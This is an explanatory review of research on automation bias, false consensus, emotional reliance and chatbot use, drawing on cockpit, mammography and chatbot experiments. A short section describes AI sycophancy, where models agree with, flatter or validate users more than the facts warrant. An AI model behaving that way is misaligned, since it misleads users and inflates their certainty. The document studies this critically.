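# Automation Bias and False Consensus in People's Use of AI

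## What automation bias, false consensus and emotional reliance are

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and neglect contrary information. The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who hold a view to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who do not hold it. Emotional reliance means turning to a system for comfort, reassurance or company so much that losing it would distress the user. Research on automation bias developed around cockpit monitors and similar aids, and research on false consensus developed around everyday choices involving other people. Both began decades before today's chatbots.

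All three can arise in the same conversation with a chatbot. A tenant might ask one whether a landlord may keep the deposit after a quarrel over a stained carpet. The tenant comes away with a belief about whether the answer is correct, and probably also one about whether other people would take the same side. The latter is a second-order belief, which is a belief about what other people believe or choose. The tenant can be right about the law and wrong about public sympathy, or the reverse, so the two beliefs need separate measures.

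### Automation bias, its two errors and complacency

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues formally defined automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes their definition in full. In other words, people follow the machine's signal as a rule of thumb instead of looking carefully for themselves, which leads to two kinds of error.

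An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pharmacist hands over two drugs that interact badly because the software gave no warning. A commission error is acting on a system's incorrect advice, as when a doctor withholds a drug the patient needs because the software raised a false alarm. Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments that included simulated flight, counts it as a commission error whether the person never checked the other instruments or checked them and followed the machine anyway. The difference between those two cases matters when choosing a remedy, because a reminder to check the instruments does not help someone who has already checked and discounted them.

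*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the same two types of error to therapy, where a psychologist may follow wrong AI advice that contradicts the clinical information at hand, or fail to act because the AI did not prompt them to.

Omission errors are fairly simple to count. The researcher arranges for the aid to give no alert for a few events, counts how many of them people miss, and gives the same events to a group with no aid. The unaided group is essential because people also overlook things without an aid. Skitka scored any response to such an event, even a wrong one, as a sign that the person had noticed it. Commission errors are harder to compare in this way because an unaided group receives no directives to follow, so Skitka treated their number as descriptive, with no baseline. Medical studies can sometimes provide a baseline.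 In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns of prescribing errors, participants also prescribed without the software. They could still make the same wrong choices unprompted, so the difference between the error rates with and without the software shows how much the software added.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate calls for. The term describes the checking, so a complacent operator may go for months without an error if the system happens to work. An operator can leave some outputs unchecked without being complacent, because an alarm that fails once in ten years needs fewer checks than one that fails every week. A researcher who calls someone complacent therefore has to say how much checking would have been enough, which also depends on how serious a missed failure would be. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*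 (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Researchers had typically considered complacency and automation bias separately, and the review proposed a single model for both.

### Trust, reliance and how to measure reliance

Trust is a state of mind, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to a system because one expects it to do well, whereas reliance is an act. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this difference in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* because trust guides the intention to rely, but people also rely on systems to save time, cut their workload or avoid a risk. For example, a clerk with two hundred forms to clear by five o'clock may accept every suggestion from software they consider poor, and a survey of trust would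 not detect that reliance.

Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, usually measured as the share of wrong advice that people accept. Under-reliance is rejecting a system's output when it is right, measured as the share of right advice that people reject. In an invented example, a user answers 20 yes-or-no questions with an aid that is wrong on 5 of them and right on 15.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Resulting rate |
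|---|---|---|---|
| Aid wrong (5 items) | 3 | 2 | Overreliance: 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Aid right (15 items) | 12 | 3 | Under-reliance: 3 of 15, or 20% |

The user made three mistakes of each kind, but the overreliance rate is three times the underreliance rate because the aid was right three times as often as it was wrong. The overreliance rate also changes sharply when there are few wrong answers. Here, accepting one more would raise it from 60% to 80%.

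The acceptance rate alone does not show any of this. The user ended with 14 correct answers out of 20, from accepting 12 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones. Reliance might still look well judged to a reader who saw only that the user accepted 15 answers, or 75%, the same as the aid's accuracy. Accepting all 20 without checking would have given 15 correct answers, one more than the user got, with an overreliance score of 100%, so that score alone is not enough to tell whether people defer too much.

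There is a further difficulty. The user might have got those three questions wrong without help, in which case acceptance was mere agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that deal with this by collecting the user's own answer before the advice appears. The switch fraction is how often people then abandon their answer for the system's. The weight of advice suits numerical estimates and is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

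weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it fully. Both measures require people to decide first, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before accepting an answer. This may well reduce the reliance the researcher set out to observe.

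All of these measures are harder to apply to open conversation. A user may adopt a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or pick up its framing of a problem several turns before it gives any advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking influence turn by turn, comparing a user's draft with the finished text, and planting errors to see whether people check the output. For questions without a correct answer, they would define overreliance as relying on the system and not getting the desired result. That definition seems too broad, because it would include someone who followed sound career advice but whose career then suffered in a recession.

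They also recommend asking how confident people are in their final answers. Confidence is informative only when compared with accuracy. Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, about 80% of them are correct. An assistant that makes people more confident without making them more accurate damages calibration, even if the overreliance rate doesn't change.

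### The false consensus effect

The name "false consensus" comes from *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), which reported in four studies that people see their own responses as relatively common. It also found that people took a response different from their own as a sign of the other person's character, but saw a response like their own as unrevealing.

The word "relatively" is important because the false consensus effect is the difference between two groups' estimates, whatever the true figure is. In a second invented example, researchers ask people whether they would report a colleague for padding expenses, and then what percentage of others would. Those who say yes estimate 65% on average, and those who say no estimate 45%, so the effect is 20 percentage points.

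If 80% of people would report the colleague, both groups have guessed too low, and the people who said yes have underestimated support for their own choice. If 30% would, both have guessed too high. The effect remains in either case because it is measured by comparing the two groups' guesses with each other, not with the true percentage.

The false consensus effect guarantees that somebody is mistaken. If those who say no expect 45% to say yes, they expect 55% to agree with them. Each camp therefore thinks it is the majority, and the two estimates of one's own support, 65% and 55%, add up to 120%. The excess over 100% is the effect. The sum does not establish who is wrong, or whether the error was unreasonable given what each person knew. Some writers use "false consensus" more loosely for any overestimate of support for one's own side. Measuring that also requires the true figure, and a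 group can show the effect in the strict sense without showing it in the loose one.

### Sycophancy

Unlike automation bias and false consensus, which are tendencies in people, sycophancy is a tendency in AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. It arises partly from training. Developers commonly adjust a language model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that existing work suggests this step can amplify sycophancy.

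One way to measure whether a model adapts its answers to the user's opinion is to ask it the same question several times, changing only the opinion the user states, and count how often the answer moves towards that opinion. For personal advice, which has no answer key, researchers can compare how often the model takes the user's side with how often disinterested people do. Some users deserve the backing they want, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

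The standard measures of reliance also miss sycophancy. Suppose the tenant with the stained carpet already believes, wrongly, that the landlord must pay, and the chatbot agrees. The tenant does not switch answers, so the switch fraction does not detect any influence. If the question were numerical, the advice would equal the first estimate, and the weight of advice would be undefined (zero divided by zero). Yet the tenant may leave more certain and feeling that they have found an ally, which affects their second-order belief as much as their legal one.

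### Emotional reliance

Trusting a system's competence means expecting its answers to be right. Emotional reliance concerns what the system does for a person's feelings and how the person would fare without it. A person can have either without the other. A chess player may follow an engine's every recommendation without feeling attached to it, while someone who talks to a chatbot every night for comfort may know that it makes mistakes about history. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore treat emotional overdependence separately from overreliance on tasks. They think attachment could increase both kinds of reliance, but list the connection as a question for future research.

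In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) used diaries, interviews and chat transcripts to study how 24 frequent users came to trust AI for emotional support. The sources of trust they identified include familiarity, which grows as the system adapts to the user, and the user's sense of controlling the conversation. Neither is good evidence that an answer is correct.

Most research relies on questionnaires. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants rated five statements about emotional dependence from 1 to 5, including "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available". A separate list of eleven items covered signs of problematic use, such as lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down. The two lists overlap somewhat, because the second includes turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety.

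The LLM-D12, a questionnaire on dependence on large language models, has separate subscales for instrumental and relationship dependency. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) gives the English items "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" for instrumental dependency and "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" for relationship dependency. The relationship items in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) include feeling less alone. Of the scales described here, the LLM-D12 comes closest to separating help with decisions from companionship, although its instrumental subscale also includes unease at deciding without the system.

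In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a 20-item inventory from interviews with people who already had emotional bonds with AI. Its four dimensions are emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Emotional realism means experiencing the AI as caring or sincere despite knowing it is artificial. Only separation anxiety corresponds closely to emotional reliance as defined here. Chen and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether the bond is harmful.

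The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) on average disagreed with the items in current dependence scales. When answers on any of these scales cluster at the low end, a person rated "more dependent" than others can still disagree with the items, only less strongly.

Chat logs avoid self-report but have their own problems. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a language model to label conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and potential dependence. If one of them detected something, narrower classifiers checked for particular cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. A person's score on each cue was the share of their conversations that contained it. In the basic version, a single message could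 flag a whole conversation, which inflates the count for long ones, so Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this. They present the labels as descriptive statistics and pair them with surveys, since a transcript provides evidence of attachment but doesn't measure it directly.

Signs of emotional reliance are rare, which makes the logs even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) limits its concern to signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. Among a million users, a detector that found all 1,500 of these people and wrongly flagged just 1% of everyone else would add nearly 10,000 false cases, so only about 13% of the people flagged would be genuine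 cases. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI also uses the label "emotional reliance" for a score that measures a model's replies. In the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document for one of its models, the score is the share of replies to deliberately difficult prompts that stay within company policy. It rose from 0.507 to 0.976 between two versions of the model. The score could improve without any user becoming less attached.

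### Three views and where they part

One view is that people defer too readily, following automated answers more than the systems' reliability warrants and overlooking evidence they could have used. Another is that most reliance is reasonable, because the systems are right often enough, and checking takes enough effort, that following them usually serves people well. A third is that the comfort and attachment involved in emotional reliance affect what people accept as true and how widely they think others share those beliefs.

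Researchers disagree about whether people notice when the AI is wrong and whether an agreeable assistant makes opinions more extreme. They also disagree about whether overestimating how many people share one's views is a bias or a fair inference from limited evidence, and about how AI affects beliefs about what other people think. Finally, they disagree about whether anything reduces misplaced reliance without also teaching people to reject good advice.

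## The case that people trust automated answers too readily

Researchers who think people defer too readily to machines accept that the machines are useful. But they argue that when people have an aid that is usually right and more reliable evidence to check it against, they stop checking and repeat the aid's mistakes. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, developed this argument in the 1990s from experiments on cockpit displays. Psychologists now make much the same argument about chatbots.

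### The simulated-cockpit experiments

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who led this work with colleagues at NASA, wanted to know whether automation created new errors while preventing others. One experiment in Skitka's report to NASA compared how people with and without an automated aid handled identical events. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

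Half of the participants had an automated monitoring aid, an on-screen panel that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map never did. The aid dealt correctly with 88 of the 100 events. It gave no alert for six, and for another six it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, a commission rate of 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results to the industry as a cause for alarm about modern cockpit design.

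The aid still did more good than harm. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 events on average and unaided students to 83.68, because the aid drew attention to ordinary events that unaided students overlooked. But aided students scored almost exactly the same as the aid, which was 88% accurate, even though they had perfect instruments and knew it. Probably no one could have scored perfectly while also working the joystick, but aided students could have caught the events the aid didn't announce, since unaided students caught nearly all of them.

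"Trust" may be the wrong word for what happened, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability. It flagged 94% of events and its directives were right 94% of the time, but the students afterwards put both figures at only about 82%. They still let its errors through, which suggests that the problem arose when they decided whether to check the gauges.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of most dials, in flight scenarios where they could make both omission and commission errors. In simulator trials described by Aviation Today, the researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show an engine fire. When the alert system gave a false fire warning, virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire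 afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The engine-fire result had no unaided group for comparison, so it is unclear how much of it was due to the display. The same article mentions a roughly comparable experiment by other researchers, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

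### How attention moves away from a reliable aid

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey give the most detailed explanation of these errors in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In their account, an operator has several tasks and cannot attend fully to all of them. At first the automated aid works well. Every gauge the operator checks agrees with the aid, so checking seems wasted, while a lapse in steering shows at once. The operator therefore checks less and steers more. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, and the operator checks even less.

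When the aid fails, an operator who has stopped looking at the gauges misses the evidence there and makes an omission or commission error. Operators who notice a failure usually start checking again, at least for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey also allow that someone may look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, which would explain some commission errors by people who did check.

The account fits a series of laboratory experiments that Parasuraman and colleagues began in the early 1990s. People doing several tasks at once caught fewer of an automated aid's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring the aid was their only task, people caught nearly all of the failures.

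A more reliable aid can also make each remaining failure more dangerous. Suppose an aid fails on 10 events in 100 and its operator catches 7 of the failures, so 3 get through. An improved version fails on only 2 in 100, but the operator has stopped looking, so both get through. Fewer failures get through in total, but the operator no longer catches any that occur. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a single uncaught failure can do.

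One of Skitka's results fits the account less well. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved. But they did not steer significantly better than the unaided students, and they found the session just as difficult. The measure may have been too coarse to show a gain, or the aided students may have stopped watching the gauges without using the spare attention for anything else.

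Eye-tracking is a more direct test. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without an AI system that marked suspicious regions. With the AI, the radiologists spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The study's abstract reports that they were also more accurate overall. The shift in attention therefore helps as long as the marks are in the right places, but the question for automation bias is whether it makes radiologists more likely to miss a tumour in an unmarked area.

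### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

Skitka and her colleagues offered other explanations, which Aviation Today summarises. The simplest is that most people take "the road of least cognitive effort". Unlike the attention account, this explanation does not require a competing task. Someone with nothing else to do may still accept an answer because checking it is tedious.

People may also defer to a computer as they would to a person in authority, especially if they assume it knows more than they do. This helps explain why some people follow the machine even after seeing evidence that contradicts it. A pilot who is struggling to keep up with events may doubt their own reading of the instruments before they doubt the computer, so apparent faith in the machine can be a lack of self-confidence.

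A third explanation, from research on groups, is that people tend to make less effort when they share a task. For example, they cheer less loudly in a crowd than alone. Skitka suggested that an operator may treat the aid as a teammate whose job is to watch the gauges. In the NASA report, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But the students filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so those who had just followed several wrong directives may have said that checking was the aid's job to excuse their errors.

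The same questionnaire shows that the more often students thought the aid gave wrong directives, the fewer errors they tended to make, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions. One sentence in the report states this relationship backwards, but its table is clear. The group as a whole underrated the aid's reliability and still followed it too readily.

Adding a second person may not help if each leaves the checking to the other. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The second crew member reduced neither omission nor commission errors, which averaged 1.85 and 3.25 out of six across the whole experiment. This result is consistent with that explanation, but the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they were often busy.

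### Evidence from medicine

Clinicians have used automated advice for decades, and their mistakes can harm patients directly. In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt searched 13,821 papers from several fields and found 74 that met their criteria. They pooled the few studies with suitable figures and found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). For example, if clinicians got 20 cases in 100 wrong without advice, they would get about 25 wrong with incorrect advice.

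This effect is far smaller than in the cockpit experiment, where omissions rose about fourteenfold. Part of the difference comes from the starting error rates, since students without the aid missed almost nothing, while clinicians without software make many mistakes. Goddard and colleagues also identified conditions that affect the bias, including heavy workload, complex tasks and lack of time. The attention account would also predict most of these.

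A 2023 experiment found much larger differences. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides the patient's further care. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms, which let the readers get used to a reliable aid, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

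| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, did about as well as the beginners when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, they did more than twice as well as the beginners but still rated only 45.5% of the images correctly. That figure is a rough estimate because there were only five very experienced readers.

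The experiment also had no unaided readings, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The table therefore compares images with correct AI suggestions to images with incorrect ones, and readers might have misread some of the second group without any AI. It is not certain that the advice caused the whole fall from 82.3% to 45.5%, although the images would have to be remarkably difficult to explain most of it.

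In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared how ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme performed with and without AI. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases on their own, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious regions. The set included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

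False alarms had the opposite effect. In the 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool, up from 21% without it. In one example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when working alone, but only two did when they could see the tool's prompts. Those prompts had suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured readers who were already worried. These readers were much more vulnerable to missing alerts than to false ones, which is a narrower problem than general deference to the tool.

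The eye-tracking data only modestly support the attention account. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers' eyes came to rest on the image 0.44 times a second when they used the tool, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half their detections. The readers may have looked in different places, or looked at a tumour and judged it less suspicious because the tool had not marked it. The order of the rounds may also have played a part, because everyone read without AI first.

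Another experiment suggests that inattention cannot be the whole explanation. Pesapane and colleagues, whose results appear in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, altered some AI recommendations to make them wrong. Radiologists who saw a wrong recommendation before reading the case followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When radiologists read the case first, they changed a correct first impression to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (34%). Saving effort does not explain these changes, because the radiologists had already examined the image. Deference to the machine, or doubt about their own reading, seems a better explanation. Experience again helped a little. When the AI came first, the least experienced readers followed the wrong recommendation in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

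These medical results all concern older kinds of system, which raise an alert, mark a region or suggest a category but do not discuss the case. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether the findings apply to an assistant that answers in paragraphs.

### Shaw and Nave's experiments on "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), two researchers at the Wharton School, make the most direct attempt to apply the argument to chatbots. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people give a tool part of a task and keep thinking about the rest. Someone who uses a calculator for the sums in a tax return is offloading. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

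Their three experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants typed in their own answers and could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. About half of its answers were wrong.

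In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 laboratory participants had a chatbot, and they opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers, which is the overreliance rate, and 92.7% of its right ones, which leaves an under-reliance rate of about 7%.

People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it scored 71.0% on questions where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. These two scores include questions on which people never opened the chat. Assuming the chatbot had no effect on those questions, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on the rest by about 27 percentage points, and its right answers raised it by about 46.

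The 27-point estimate is a better guide to the harm than the 80% overreliance rate, because many people who followed the chatbot into an error would have made it anyway. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of by themselves, and unaided participants got more than half of the questions wrong. As in the cockpit, people with the aid did better on average, even though it was wrong half the time. They answered roughly 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for people without it.

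The chatbot raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants with the chatbot rated their overall confidence in their answers at 77.0 on average, and those without it at 65.3. Both groups were overconfident, by about 26 points with the chatbot and about 20 without it. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

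In the second experiment, with 485 participants, some had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, with 450, some earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately after every answer whether it was right. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot, for comparison. The table shows the accuracy of frequent users, who opened the chat at least twice, except in the unaided column, which covers all participants in each condition.

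| Condition | Unaided | Frequent users, chatbot right | Frequent users, chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure made people less accurate but no more likely to follow the chatbot. Participants who consulted it followed 74.6% of its wrong answers with unlimited time and 72.3% with the time limit. Shaw and Nave had expected the time limit to increase reliance, but it mainly reduced the number of people who rejected a wrong answer and then found the right one. Running out of time also counted as an error.

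Reward and feedback had a larger effect. With both, participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of its right ones. People can evidently be more selective when they have a reason to be, but these participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though the feedback showed them that the chatbot was unreliable. Frequent users scored 40.6% when the chatbot was wrong, while people with the same reward and feedback scored 64.2% on a question they answered alone.

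The third experiment also measured participants' confidence on each question. Confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it was not. It did not differ significantly between right and wrong chatbot answers. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher was associated with 22% better odds of being correct. Other researchers have tested assistants that decline to answer or that are always wrong.

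Some people were much more susceptible than others. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people's accuracy depended more on the chatbot's accuracy if they trusted AI more. It depended less on the chatbot's accuracy if they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, or scored higher on a short intelligence test. However, intelligence scores predicted resistance to wrong answers in the first experiment but did not predict who followed the chatbot in the second. Participants completed the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so those who had found the chatbot helpful may have reported more trust in AI for that reason.

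The weakest step in Shaw and Nave's argument is the inference from what participants did to what they were thinking. When people opened the chat and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which the researchers count as surrender. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, which counts as offloading. But someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as surrendering. So would someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. The experiments show clearly that wrong answers from a chatbot reduce accuracy, but they show less clearly that people had stopped thinking.

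The questions are also unusual. They are short, have a known answer and were chosen because a wrong answer is tempting. Critics of this line of research argue that laboratory tasks like these inflate the bias.

### What fluent answers add

Shaw and Nave argue that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative, and so do not feel the doubt that would normally make them stop and think. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because all of their chatbot's answers came with an explanation in the same assured style. A test would need to give some people the same wrong answers without an explanation, or in a hesitant tone, and see whether they followed fewer of them.

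Conversation probably strengthens the older mechanisms in other ways too. A cockpit alert gives no reasons, so checking it means looking at something else. A chatbot does give reasons, and reading them can feel like checking, although they come from the same source as the answer and may contain the same error. A real check also takes more effort. The students in the cockpit experiment had perfectly accurate gauges a few centimetres from the aid, whereas someone with a legal or medical question has to find another source, understand it and decide whether it is any better.

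The attention account suggests a further problem with an assistant that answers questions on any subject. A cockpit aid does one job, so its operator can learn how often it fails. Someone who has had months of good answers about spreadsheets may check less when they ask the assistant about a drug interaction, even though its accuracy on spreadsheets is weak evidence of its accuracy on drug interactions.

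People may also see their own responsibility differently when they use a chatbot. Students in the cockpit could regard watching the gauges as the aid's job, but a chatbot user asks the question, reads the reply and types the answer. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to see the AI's reasoning as their own. That would fit the rise in confidence, but the participants were not asked whose reasoning they thought it was.

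Omission errors also become harder to spot. The tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit could get an accurate account of the law that leaves out the deadline for disputing the decision. In the cockpit experiment, the gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds even when the aid failed to announce it, but nothing on the tenant's screen shows that the deadline is missing.

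## The case that most reliance on AI is reasonable

Anyone who follows advice from a source more reliable than they are will sometimes make a mistake they would have avoided alone. A driver who always obeys a navigation app will sometimes get stuck in traffic that their old route would have avoided, but may still spend fewer hours in traffic over the year. When someone accepts a wrong answer, that therefore shows only that the source was wrong that time. To call it bias, a researcher has to show that the person could have done better by following a different rule, given what they knew and how much time they had.

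A study by Shaw and Nave that worries critics gives this view some support. In its first experiment, chatbot users followed most of the wrong answers they looked up, but overall they outscored the people working without help.

### The arithmetic of following and overriding

Suppose an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, while a user working alone would get 70 right. A user who accepts every answer scores 90. Another user checks every answer and corrects 4 of the aid's 10 errors but overturns 9 correct answers, for a score of 90 + 4 − 9 = 85.

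| What the user does | Aid's errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Final score | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 | 100% |
| Checks everything | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 85 | 60% |

The user who checks catches 40% of the errors and spoils only 10% of the right answers. But right answers are nine times as common as errors, so this user, without being careless, spoils nine right answers for every four errors they catch. The overreliance rate alone still makes this user look much the better of the two.

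The general condition needs three quantities. Let *p* be the share of questions the aid gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the user corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the user overturns. Checking everything beats accepting everything when

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *f*, or equivalently *c* ÷ *f* > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the user must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one for checking to help. This user is only four times as likely. If the aid got only 70 answers out of 100 right, the same user's checking would raise the score to 75. The break-even point for this user is an aid that is right 80% of the time. So as an aid improves, checking that used to help can start to do harm, even though the user is as good at it as before.

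On a single yes-or-no question, a user gains accuracy by overriding the aid when the user's own answer is more likely to be right, even given that the aid disagrees. The user in the example overrode the aid 13 times and was right 4 times (31%).

So far every mistake has counted the same, which is often unrealistic. If each error the user catches matters more than two and a quarter times as much as each error the user introduces, checking is worthwhile even though it lowers the score from 90 to 85. A radiologist who thinks a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall may be right to second-guess the software's all-clears, even if this makes the radiologist less accurate overall.

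Checking also takes time. Imagine a more skilled user who corrects 6 errors and overturns 2 right answers, for a score of 94. If each check takes three minutes, checking all 100 answers takes five hours, or 75 minutes for each of the four right answers gained. That could be worthwhile for prescriptions, but hardly anyone would do it for film recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier research that models reliance as this kind of decision, in which people weigh how likely the system is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. They also mention "resource-rational" analysis, a way of working out the best use of limited time and attention.

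If most reliance on AI is reasonable, we would expect busy people to accept more advice, including more wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues listed heavy workload and lack of time among the conditions that affect automation bias, but a sensible person would also check less under those conditions. The finding therefore can't show whether people are biased or reasonable unless someone also works out how much checking the situation called for.

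*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* shows how a leaning towards agreement can be reasonable. It used participants' choices and response times to fit a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to agree or disagree with the advice. Participants began closer to agreeing, so they needed less evidence to accept the advice than to reject it. The advice was usually consistent with the case, and someone who knows that should start out expecting to agree. When the case contradicted the advice, the evidence participants gathered still moved them towards disagreeing. They were slower to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, although they agreed with both equally often.

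Similar defences exist for the false consensus effect and for the use of flattering chatbots. A person's own opinion is some evidence of what others think, and users may discount praise that they expect from a chatbot.

### What rejecting good advice can cost

In one recent comparison, an AI system was far better at medical diagnosis than the people it would advise. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis in 83% and physicians with reference materials in 36%. Park (2026), in *"Better than a doctor"*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, puts the number of cases at 304 and adds that physicians without textbooks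 or web search were right in 22%.

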